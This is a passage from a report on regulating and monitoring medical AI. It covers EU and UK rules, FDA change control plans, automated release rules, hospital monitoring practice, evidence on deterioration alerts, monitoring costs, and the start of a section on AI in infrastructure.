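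The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law known as the digital omnibus. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients, now have until December 2027. AI in products already covered by safety laws, including medical devices, has until August 2028. The delay covers the rules that define high-risk systems, the technical requirements for them, and the duties of makers and operators, including Article 26. It doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a separate chapter. But Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them start on the later dates, so it probably has no practical effect until then.

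The monitoring plan is also less clearly defined than it was meant to be. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, having proposed in the omnibus to replace the template with guidance. Guidance would let device makers adapt their existing plans, but it would also make plans from different makers harder to compare.

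The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though makers and operators of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Articles 26 and 72 might therefore not apply for years to a locked model sold to private hospitals in 2027, although its maker would still be subject to device law.

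The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise device law could matter more than the delay. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties, including Articles 26 and 72, do not apply directly. The Commission could then bring some requirements into device law through later legislation. The proposal would also require periodic safety reports from makers less often. The European Parliament and the Council of member states must both agree before it takes effect. Supporters point out that the move would spare makers two overlapping sets of rules, and Article 72 does largely repeat what device law requires of them. But device law has no real equivalent of Article 26 for hospitals that buy their systems.

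### Britain and the international draft

Britain's stronger surveillance rules for medical devices apply to those put on the market or into service in England, Scotland and Wales from 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Makers must have a surveillance plan, collect data for as long as the device is in use, and summarise the findings in regular reports. The rules cover AI only as one kind of device and specify no measure of drift. They also give hospitals no general duty to monitor the AI systems they buy.

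Britain still classifies devices under older rules than the EU, and those rules put much stand-alone software in the lowest risk class. Makers of devices in that class write a simpler report, and no outside body assesses most of these devices before sale. A maker can therefore need yearly reports and outside audits for a model in Germany but neither for the same model in England.

IMDRF's April 2026 draft framework, N93, also makes the maker legally responsible for monitoring, and it may eventually make national rules more similar. Even a final version would take effect only where a national regulator adopted it.

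### Who must do what, and from when

| Duty | Duty-holder | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quality system: feedback, complaints, correction | Maker | Binding | February 2026 in its present form |
| US studies and surveillance of particular devices | Maker | Binding once the FDA imposes them | Set for each device |
| US life-cycle guidance: plan for monitoring performance | Maker | Recommendation | Draft of January 2025 |
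| US ideas for generative devices: repeated benchmarks, sampled review, drift checks | Mainly the maker; the FDA has asked how to share the work | None | Discussion paper of August 2026 |
| EU device law: active surveillance and periodic reports | Maker | Binding | May 2021 |
| EU device law: review of devices built in-house | Hospital | Binding | May 2021 |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring system and plan | Maker | Binding, but without practical effect until the high-risk rules apply | December 2027 for high-risk uses, August 2028 for medical devices |
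| AI Act, Article 26: monitoring, oversight, logs, suspension | Hospital | Binding once it applies | December 2027 for high-risk uses, August 2028 for medical devices |
| British surveillance rules: plan, data collection, reports | Maker | Binding | June 2025 |
| IMDRF draft N93: monitoring over the life cycle | Maker, with data from hospitals | None unless a regulator adopts it | Draft of April 2026 |

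## How may a medical AI system be changed, rolled back or withdrawn?

A medical AI system that never changes becomes outdated as patients, tests and equipment change. An update can correct this, but it can also introduce faults that don't show up in average performance. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 10 of 100 true cases, and only five of the missed cases are the same. Sensitivity stays at 90%, but the new version misses five patients whom the old one would have caught. Staff who were used to the old version's weaknesses also have to learn where the new one is weak.

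Device law has mostly made it slow to change a medical AI system. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so later changes generally need another submission. In the EU, an update may require a new assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell a fixed model there.

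### Choosing a response to an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to rule out a broken data feed, because any other remedy would rely on bad data if the feed were broken. If the feed is sound, the operator and maker have several options.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many alerts or missed cases, though the model still ranks patients well | Sensitivity and positive predictive value at the new threshold, on recent local patients |
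| Narrower use | Poor results in one group, site or type of machine | Separate results for that group and for everyone else |
| Recalibration | Predicted risks that are consistently too high or too low | Recent outcomes, compared with predictions in each band of risk |
| Retraining | A changed link between inputs and outcomes | New cases with known outcomes, and a separate set for testing |
| Rollback | A fault that began with an update | Proof that the earlier version works with today's data |
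| Suspension | Possible serious harm from an unknown cause | A credible sign of harm, and a working fallback |
| Retirement | No benefit, or nobody able to maintain the tool | Patients' outcomes with and without it |

An operator can usually narrow a tool's use or suspend it, and can often change its threshold. Other changes to the model normally require the maker's involvement.

Recalibration is the cheapest repair to the model itself. It leaves the model alone and adjusts its output:

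new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The analyst estimates only a and b, which takes far fewer cases than retraining. In the earlier example of a disease that becomes half as common, a is −0.69 and b is 1. Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly. It can also change which patients trigger an alert, so whoever recalibrates a model has to reconsider the alert threshold too. In the example, a patient who used to score 30% now scores 18% and no longer triggers an alert set at 20%.

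Retraining can fix more problems, but the model can also learn the effects of its own alerts, as in the sepsis example. Rollback is quick and familiar from other software, but it helps only if the update caused the fault. If the patient population has changed, the earlier version is even more out of date. The earlier version may also fail on current data. For example, a version of CHARTwatch from before the hospital changed its troponin test would misinterpret every new troponin result.

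### Permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker obtain permission for certain changes before making them. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. Congress added these plans to the device statute in December 2022. The FDA's current advice on writing one is its final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance is not binding, but a maker must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, warn that departing from the plan can make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", and US law forbids the sale of such devices.

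The plan has the same three parts as in the previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The first part, the description of modifications, lists a small number of specific changes. For example, a maker could propose to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a stated margin, but "improve accuracy" would be too vague. The description must also specify whether software or a person will make each change, whether all hospitals will get the same version, and how often updates will come. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

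The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It lists the triggers for retraining, such as observed drift or a certain amount of new data. If an update fails its test because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and must not release the update.

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. If updates were compared only with the latest version, small losses could accumulate unnoticed. For example, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by one percentage point could all pass a test that allowed a loss of two, and sensitivity would end up five points lower.

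The agency also asks how makers will avoid overusing their test data. If a maker tests 20 retrained models on the same 200 positive cases, and each has a true sensitivity of 90%, the best will score about 94% by luck. The effect is smaller if the models make the same mistakes, but the maker still needs fresh test cases from time to time.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

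Labelling should state that the device has such a plan. After an update, it should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and which data the maker used. This information helps a hospital only if somebody there reads it and retests the model at the local threshold. The 2024 text covers rollback only in a question about whether the maker will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Another question is whether users may decline an update. Letting them decline gives hospitals more control, but the maker then has to monitor several versions at once.

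### Adding a new X-ray machine

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker has validated it on certain X-ray machines and wants to add others. The maker's plan lists this change and requires performance on the new machines to be statistically equivalent to that on the old ones.

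The FDA gives no figures, but the work could be considerable. Suppose sensitivity is 90% on the old machines and the maker has to show that it is no more than 5 points lower on a new one. If the new machine is really just as good, an 80% chance of showing this, with a 5% risk of passing a machine that is 5 points worse, requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 223

The maker needs 223 X-rays with misplaced tubes. If 2% of X-rays show one, it needs about 11,000 images to find that many. For an established machine, it could pick out the 223 from hospital archives, but there are no archived images from a newly launched one.

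The maker also has to report the new machine separately, because a pooled figure could hide poor results on it.

The table applies the FDA's rules and its other examples to this product.

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Add an X-ray machine covered by the plan, after passing the planned test | No |
| Retrain to raise sensitivity, as planned | No |
| Make a planned change, but judge it by a different reference standard from the one in the protocol | Yes, in most cases |
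| Accept images from a different technology, such as a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Also detect a collapsed lung | Yes |
| Offer the software directly to patients | Yes |
| Rewrite the plan | Yes, in general |
| Fix a minor fault that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No, but the maker must document it |

The collapsed-lung function would need a submission even if it proved as accurate as the original one, because the FDA never reviewed that use.

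Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, went through this process when it was updated. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

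These plans suit improvements that a maker can foresee. A plan that listed drift as a trigger for retraining could also have applied when the Toronto doctors changed how they ordered tests, although nobody had predicted that change. A repair that requires a new kind of input or a different use would still need a submission, however urgent it is.

### Few devices have a plan

Most newly authorised AI-enabled devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (17%), with more than half of those 28 in radiology. If both studies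 counted the same way, 2024 would account for about two thirds of the plans from all three years, so they may have defined devices or plans differently.

Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Since the FDA expects a protocol and an impact assessment in every plan, makers may have prepared the missing ones without disclosing them. A hospital would have trouble finding out what might change in a device with such gaps. Among plans with a notification scheme, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 30% involved writing to users directly.

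The team calls the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspects there are barriers that nobody has identified. Some makers may not intend to change their models, or may prefer to file a new submission once they know what changes they want. The figures are counts of plans, so we can't tell from them how many updates reached patients.

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker defined them in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Current EU device law has no equivalent, though the proposed revision would add one.

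### Automatic rules for releasing an update

A plan still needs someone to turn it into decisions. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, wrote rules that a program can apply after each round of retraining. The team, led from the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, published the framework in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. The program tests the updated model on a fixed set of patients that never enters training. It separately checks the model already in use against newly arrived data. Afdideh and colleagues used these rules for a sepsis model:

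| Output | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or performance too far below that of the first approved version |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | A shift in 30% to 70% of monitored inputs, or a poor score for fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm, issued separately | The model in use falls below its safety floor or well below its earlier performance, or more than 90% of inputs shift |

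Keeping the alarm separate from the release decision is the most useful idea here, because a hospital needs to know both whether the update is fit to release and whether the current version is still safe. If the update is unfit and the current version is unsafe, the hospital has to turn to its fallback.

The sepsis test used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 reserved as the fixed test set. The program approved the first six versions, all trained on ordinary data from that hospital. The team then constructed five more rounds to produce each possible output, partly by adding patients from another hospital and corrupting data. The program gave one conditional approval, one referral for clinical review, two approvals (one with an alarm) and one rejection with an alarm. This confirms that the rules work as written, but it is not evidence that the rules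 would detect unplanned faults, because the team designed the faults in the test.

The results also show weaknesses in the rules. In round 7, the program referred a model with 70.2% sensitivity for review because that was 2.1 points below the first version's, and the limit was 1.5. In round 8, it approved a model with 69.7% sensitivity because the full system defers that comparison when the alarm fires. Approving a weaker replacement might be right if the current model is failing badly, but a clinician should probably make that choice.

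The program also accepted a large increase in false alarms. The model it approved in round 9 raised them for 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% for the first version, and passed because its specificity was still far above 60%. The drift rule also has a gap, because a shift in 80% of inputs would not by itself trigger closer monitoring or an alarm.

Afdideh and colleagues also ran a fairer test of drift detection, using unaltered data from the two hospitals. They drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital. At the 30% threshold, the program detected drift in none of the second hospital's 100-patient batches, 11% of its 200-patient batches and all of its 500-patient batches. It raised no false alarms. A ward the size of St. Michael's would need more than six weeks to admit 500 patients. The method detects only changed inputs, so it would miss concept drift unless accuracy also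 fell.

A second test applied the framework to software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, using data from 2,601 people before or after treatment. The team measured how closely the software's outlines overlapped with reference outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. The framework rejected the first two updates, approved the next five (two with alarms) and rejected the last five. Between rounds 7 and 11, overlap fell from 0.742 to 0.707 on the fixed test set but rose from 0.892 to 0.931 on newly arriving scans.

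The newer scans may have been easier. But if a hospital's patients had changed, a model that adapted to them would score worse on a fixed test set. A maker has to refresh the set occasionally, and should test models on both the old and new sets when it does. Both tests were simulations on past data, so nobody yet knows whether the framework would help patients.

### When a supplier changes the underlying model

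A medical device built on another company's general-purpose model can change even if the device maker does nothing. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the model can affect which requests the device refuses and how it formats its answers, and that the device maker may know little about how the model works.

The maker can keep some control through version pinning, which means its software requests one dated version of the model instead of the newest. This prevents most unannounced changes, but the supplier may still alter the filters around the model and will eventually retire the old version. In 2025 Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The FDA's target for deciding on a 510(k) submission is 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the maker's answers. A maker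 that needed clearance for the replacement could therefore lose the old model before the FDA decides.

A contract can require longer notice, ideally with a period when both versions are available so that the maker can run the same cases through each. Canvas Medical's tests of Hyperscribe showed that such testing need not be expensive. A maker should also look at the worst answers, since the median score can improve even as a new and dangerous kind of error appears. Alternatively, a maker can use a model that its developer allows others to download, and keep a copy for as long as it likes, but it then has to secure and run the model.

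The FDA has not settled how to regulate changes to generative AI-enabled medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from the maker recording the change in its quality system to the FDA authorising it beforehand. It includes predetermined change control plans as one possible route.

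The August discussion paper also proposes a master file, which the model's developer would submit to the FDA in confidence. It could cover training methods, known limitations, safety measures and tests on healthcare tasks, according to HLTH (2026). Several device makers could then refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing its confidential contents. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in its capsules without telling the drug companies that use them.

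The comparison also shows the idea's limits. A capsule has a stable recipe, whereas a file on a general-purpose model is accurate only until the next version. The FDA would learn more about the model, but device makers would get no warning of a change unless the developer also had to notify them. Filing would be voluntary, and a developer with few medical customers might not bother. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, so device makers would remain responsible for their own products.

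### Switching a tool off

The operator can usually act fastest. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts within weeks of the pandemic's arrival without waiting for Epic or a regulator. A maker can withdraw a version from all its customers. The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but makers start nearly all recalls themselves. For software, a recall often means installing a correction while the product stays in use.

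A hospital needs someone on every shift with the authority to suspend an AI tool, because a committee that meets monthly can decide whether to retire the tool but can't respond to a dangerous fault on a Saturday night. That person should not need proof of what caused the fault before suspending the tool, but restarting it should require more evidence, including a test of the repair.

Switching off a medical AI system can harm patients. If CHARTwatch prevented about 20 deaths a year, pausing it for a month would lead to one or two more deaths. This favours suspending a system briefly while staff look for an obvious fault, then deciding whether its known benefit outweighs the suspected harm. The case for leaving a tool on is much weaker if it has never been shown to help patients.

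Care also has to continue for patients the tool has already flagged. On a ward like the one at St. Michael's, nurses could keep measuring those patients' vital signs every four hours until a doctor reviews each case. Staff have to assess everyone else by the older method and know that a missing alert no longer means low risk. The hospital must also check whether other software uses the tool's scores, since a program might read a missing score as zero.

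### When the maker closes or ends support

A model that runs on the maker's servers stops working when the maker shuts them down, and the hospital will notice. A model installed on the hospital's own computers can keep producing scores for years with nobody to fix security holes, investigate complaints or adapt it to a new laboratory test.

The best-known warning involves retinal implants that did not use AI. Second Sight, an American company, made the implants, which gave some blind people limited vision. It nearly went out of business in 2020, leaving more than 350 users with implants that nobody could reliably repair or replace. A prediction model is easier to replace than an implant, but a hospital may still lose the logs it needs to investigate past errors.

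Contracts can reduce these risks by requiring notice before support ends, a copy of the logs and help with moving to another product. Some also require the maker to deposit the source code with a third party, which releases it if the maker fails. The code alone is of little use to a hospital without engineers who understand it. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the maker's legal duties. For many hospitals, retiring the system will be more realistic than maintaining it themselves.

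Published figures on how often hospitals retire AI tools are hard to find. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which had passed 1,500 entries by June 2026, records authorisations but not whether the products are still in use. The slow replacement of Epic's original sepsis model suggests that old versions can persist long after a better one exists. But the American Hospital Association has said that some decision-support tools last only about six months, though it did not say how many. Hospitals could supply the missing figures by recording the date and reason each time they permanently switch off a tool.

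## What do hospitals do in practice, and what does it cost?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check it, although the law rarely requires them to. The best national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with federal funding. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Those hospitals described their checks as follows:

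| Check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Very few hospitals reported doing no monitoring after launch, but 18% answered "don't know". The respondent was typically the chief information officer, so these hospitals either did no monitoring or did it without the knowledge of the person best placed to describe it.

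An earlier analysis by Nong and colleagues (2025) reported less testing. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, it used the 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues' figures for the same year are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias when counting hospitals that tested at least some models, and 63% and 44% when counting only those that tested all or most. Nong and colleagues therefore seem to have counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. By that count, a larger share of hospitals tested their models in 2024, especially for bias.

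Only about half of hospitals responded, and they described their own conduct. "Monitoring" could mean a monthly comparison with outcomes or a single check of the alert count. The figures also leave out generative AI, such as tools that draft clinical notes.

### Which hospitals test their models?

Hospitals with more resources are much more likely to use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2024 |
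|---|---|
| 400 or more beds | 96% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Rural | 56% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, among hospitals using predictive AI, Nong and colleagues found more local testing at those with higher profit margins, those in larger systems and those that built their own models.

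This is roughly the reverse of what patients need. A hospital that builds a model has already seen how it performs on local patients, while one that buys a model has only the maker's figures. Of hospitals using predictive AI, 80% have at least one model from their health records supplier. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's models at 34 sites. The average AUC was consistently lower than Epic had reported, and for three models it fell below the uncertainty range Epic had given. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

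A local test should also compare the AI system with a simpler alternative, because the system's own past performance doesn't show whether a simpler tool would do as well. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores on the same patients at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. Epic's Deterioration Index had an AUC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 of NEWS2, a free score that a nurse can add up by hand. The best of the six was eCART, a commercial score that Edelson and Churpek helped to develop, so others need to confirm that result.

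### Deterioration alerts at Duke and in New Jersey

Duke's deterioration model fetches new data every 20 minutes and pages staff if a patient's risk is above a threshold, according to DIHI. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. DIHI adjusts the tool at each hospital with the staff who respond to the pages.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, bought its model, the Deterioration Index, from Epic and spent several years preparing to use it widely. In February 2023 it formed a committee with members from several professions to test the model at its main hospital, Becker's Hospital Review reports. The committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, found them too sensitive, and adjusted them. It decided to send the alerts to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to patients in trouble anywhere in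 the hospital, instead of to each patient's own nurse or doctor.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the resulting system. When a patient's score is above 60, the system sends a message to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care or has had a rapid response call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) says it also trained clinicians and monitored the tool continuously, but its account gives no review schedule or rule for switching the tool off.

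The Duke and RWJBarnabas programmes would interpret a change in the number of rapid response calls in opposite ways. Duke aims to reduce these calls, on the theory that earlier care prevents emergencies. RWJBarnabas treats an increase as a sign that its programme is working, since its alerts are meant to prompt them. Both positions are reasonable, but a hospital has to choose one before it sees the results.

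### What PACS-AI learned

PACS-AI is open-source software that lets a hospital run imaging models on its own computers and show the results in the viewer that doctors already use. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe its installation at six Canadian hospitals. Two of them, the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa, use it on current patients, while the other four mainly analyse old images. It has most of the parts of a complete monitoring programme:

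| Part | How PACS-AI handles it |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A registry of models and versions, each with a label giving its intended use, known failures and date of last testing |
| Local test | Ten benchmark examinations, on which the model must reproduce its earlier results at each new hospital |
| Silent running | Required before clinicians see any output |
| Review | Clinicians' weekly approval rate, compared with a set threshold |
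| Stopping rule | If a fairness limit is breached, a return to silent testing, then rollback if the problem persists |

The team introduced the ten examinations because it had found that different versions of PyTorch, a common AI software library, processed images differently, which changed the models' results. Ten cases are enough to expose that kind of fault but far too few to measure accuracy. An audit of the registry also found models with missing files and a label that named the wrong type of scan. None of the models with these defects had reached clinicians.

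In Montreal, three models that analyze X-ray videos of the heart's arteries were given 607 jobs between 6 June and 22 July 2026. Of these, 92 failed, all because the imaging study contained no images of the type the model needed. In each case, the software displayed the reason instead of running the model. This is much safer than failing without a warning, which could lead a doctor to assume that the model found nothing wrong.

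Feedback from clinicians was harder to interpret. They rated 638 reports over 13 weeks, and 78% of the ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 said the model had missed an important finding, which was the most common complaint. But the ratings covered only 15% of reports, and clinicians looked more often at cases that the software had flagged or that they disagreed with, so the positive share could be higher or lower if they rated every report. Kadoury and colleagues therefore warn against treating positive ratings as a measure of accuracy.

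The labels can disclose weaknesses. DeepRV, which estimates how well the right side of the heart is pumping, had an AUC of 0.83 in a live test on 82 heart attack patients. Its listed limitations include an AUC of 0.65 in heart attack patients overall and 0.55, barely better than chance, when the blockage was in the right coronary artery. Blockages there are the usual cause of damage to the right side, so a doctor who knew only the 0.83 figure would rely on the model most for the patients in whom it performs worst.

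Kadoury and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of infrastructure for running, checking and correcting models, and that the models were rarely the problem. Each hospital needed its own connection to the image archive and access to powerful graphics processors. The team did not measure whether patients did better or say who decides on a rollback. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) recommends deciding before a tool goes live who can override it immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to restart.

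### A voluntary standard

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published nonbinding guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues) lists the guidance's themes as governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reporting of safety events, and assessment of risk and bias.

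In 2026 CHAI followed it with detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the same principles. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* says any healthcare organisation can apply, and that the standards include monitoring the safety and performance of AI tools. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), another New Jersey system, announced it was the first health system to be certified.

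The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not how well any particular product works. A certified hospital could still be running a model that performs badly, though it should be more likely to notice. Hospitals would have a much stronger reason to meet the standard if the Joint Commission made it part of ordinary accreditation, because they rely on accreditation to show that they meet the conditions for Medicare payments.

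### Did the New Jersey alerts save lives?

In *NEJM AI*, Nahass and colleagues (2026) report on the RWJBarnabas programme at 11 hospitals. They compared patients whose scores put them in the highest-risk group before the rollout with those in that group afterwards, 23,132 patients in all. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Cheng (2026) rates the evidence as good in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

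After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, from 0.300 to 0.229, so patients after the rollout were probably less ill, and the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. The adjusted result is equivalent to a fall in mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, which would still be a large effect.

As with CHARTwatch, more than the alerts changed between the two periods. The hospital system was finishing its move to Epic's records during these years, so staff were getting used to new software. Staffing, treatments and the mix of infections may have changed too. Hospitals that had not yet received the alerts could have served as a comparison, but a rapid rollout leaves little time for that comparison.

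The way the study selected patients is another concern. Patients entered the high-risk group when they reached a certain score, which depends on how often staff measure vital signs. If the programme led nurses to measure more often, they would catch brief abnormalities in patients who were not very ill. For example, adding 330 such patients, 5% of whom die, to 1,000 patients with a death rate of 23.1% would lower the combined rate to 18.6% without saving anyone. Risk adjustment should correct for some of this. A fall in deaths among all admissions would be more convincing, because that group includes every patient regardless of score.

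Another check is to look at deaths among patients who score just below the threshold. These patients are in the same hospitals at the same time and are almost as ill, but they don't trigger the call. If their death rate fell as much as the rate above the threshold, something other than the call probably caused the fall. If it didn't fall, the case for the alerts is stronger. This comparison can still mislead, because training and heightened awareness may help patients on both sides of the threshold.

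The Stanford study *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this kind of comparison. According to The Hospitalist, four general medical units admitted 9,938 patients during the study and used the same Epic index, which alerted nurses and doctors at a score of 65. At that threshold, alerts reduced rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests, counted together, by 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large, and the result applies only to patients near the threshold. Because the study counted rapid response calls as bad outcomes, the New Jersey programme might have looked harmful by the same measure.

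Together the two studies are reasonable evidence that alerts can help when a trained team responds to them. Nahass and colleagues credit the combination of education, awareness, alerts and automatic calls, so a hospital that copied only the software should not expect the same result. Across the wider research, the evidence is weaker. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found limited and inconsistent evidence that warning scores improve patients' outcomes.

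A hospital that adopts such a programme can keep tracking deaths to see whether the benefit lasts, if it has enough high-risk patients. With 1,000 of these patients a year and a true death rate of 18.6%, the observed rate will usually be between 16% and 21%, so a return to 23.1% would stand out. With 200 patients, the usual range is 13% to 24%, which includes 23.1%, so the hospital could lose the whole benefit without being able to tell.

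### Does monitoring itself prevent harm?

Nahass and colleagues compared a monitored tool with no tool, so their study doesn't show whether the monitoring helped. RWJBarnabas might have achieved the same fall in deaths if it had tuned the alerts once and not monitored them afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to compare hospitals that use the same model with more and less monitoring, and no such trial has been published.

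The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on faults that it has caught. CHARTwatch's silent period exposed two data errors before any nurse saw an alert, and PACS-AI's checks kept defective models away from clinicians. These examples are convincing, and in both cases staff found the faults before launch and had the power to fix them. There is less evidence for routine checks in later years.

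Hospitals could gather more evidence cheaply by recording what happens after each review. If a committee has reviewed 40 reports in two years and changed nothing, either the models are very stable or the reports are measuring the wrong things. To find out which, the hospital could introduce a known fault into a test copy of the system and see whether the monitoring detects it.

### The cost of checking a model

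Hospitals have published almost nothing on how much staff time or money it takes to monitor each model. The closest figures come from Canvas Medical, the maker of Hyperscribe, which spent $25,000 and 919 clinician hours testing it.

The cost depends mostly on how the hospital gets its ground truth. Deaths and intensive care transfers are already in the record, so once someone has written the program, counting them each month costs very little. Other outcomes require a clinician to read patients' charts. Suppose a hospital reviews 600 charts per model every quarter, at ten minutes each and $100 an hour. These are assumed figures, but they show the scale:

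| | One model | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year | 400 | 8,000 |
| Cost a year | $40,000 | $800,000 |

Chart review for twenty models would take more than four full-time clinicians. A hospital with that many models would do better to reserve chart review for the few that could cause serious harm and rely on automatic counts for the rest.

The number of charts needed for a given precision barely depends on hospital size. At $40,000 per model, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year pays $1 per admission, and one with 4,000 pays $10. This probably helps explain why poorer and smaller hospitals test less. Imposing the same duty on every hospital would therefore fall hardest on those least able to meet it.

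### Who should pay?

Makers and hospitals each have an argument that the other should pay for checking AI models. Replying to the review of its models, Epic said it already advises customers to validate models locally, which puts the work on hospitals. The American Hospital Association wants makers to monitor the models because many hospitals lack the staff. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers, reports that the association also wants federal agencies to work together on training, technical assistance and possibly funding.

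Makers can spread the cost of monitoring over hundreds of customers, and having to pay for it would give them a reason to build models that are easy to monitor. They would pass on much of the cost in their prices, but a small hospital would then pay for a share of one system instead of building its own. However, a maker benefits from favourable results, and it can't tell whether a poor outcome came from the model or from a ward where nobody answered the alerts.

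It would probably be cheapest for the record supplier to build the measurements into its software, since it already holds the predictions and many of the outcomes. Among US hospitals, 90% of those that use the leading supplier use predictive AI, as do half of the rest, so a few suppliers could reach most of the models in use. Hospitals would still have to review difficult cases and act on the results. They would also need access to the underlying data and definitions, because a maker's choice of what to count can make its product look much better, as the dispute over Epic's sepsis model showed.

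## How do infrastructure operators keep AI within safe limits?

Most AI in power, water and transport networks makes forecasts or recommendations, and a person or an ordinary control program controls the equipment. Dangerous faults are too rare for accuracy figures alone to prove such a system safe, so infrastructure operators also restrict what it can do. Hospitals often depend on a clinician to catch a bad output, but a plant can have separate equipment that blocks dangerous commands, whether they come from a person or from software.

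### Where AI is in use

| Use | What the AI may do | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and solar power | Inform the schedule for power stations | Documented use, some measured results |
| Predictive maintenance and inspection | Recommend repairs | Documented use, few measured results |
| Leak detection | Direct a crew to a stretch of pipe | Commercial products, little independent testing |
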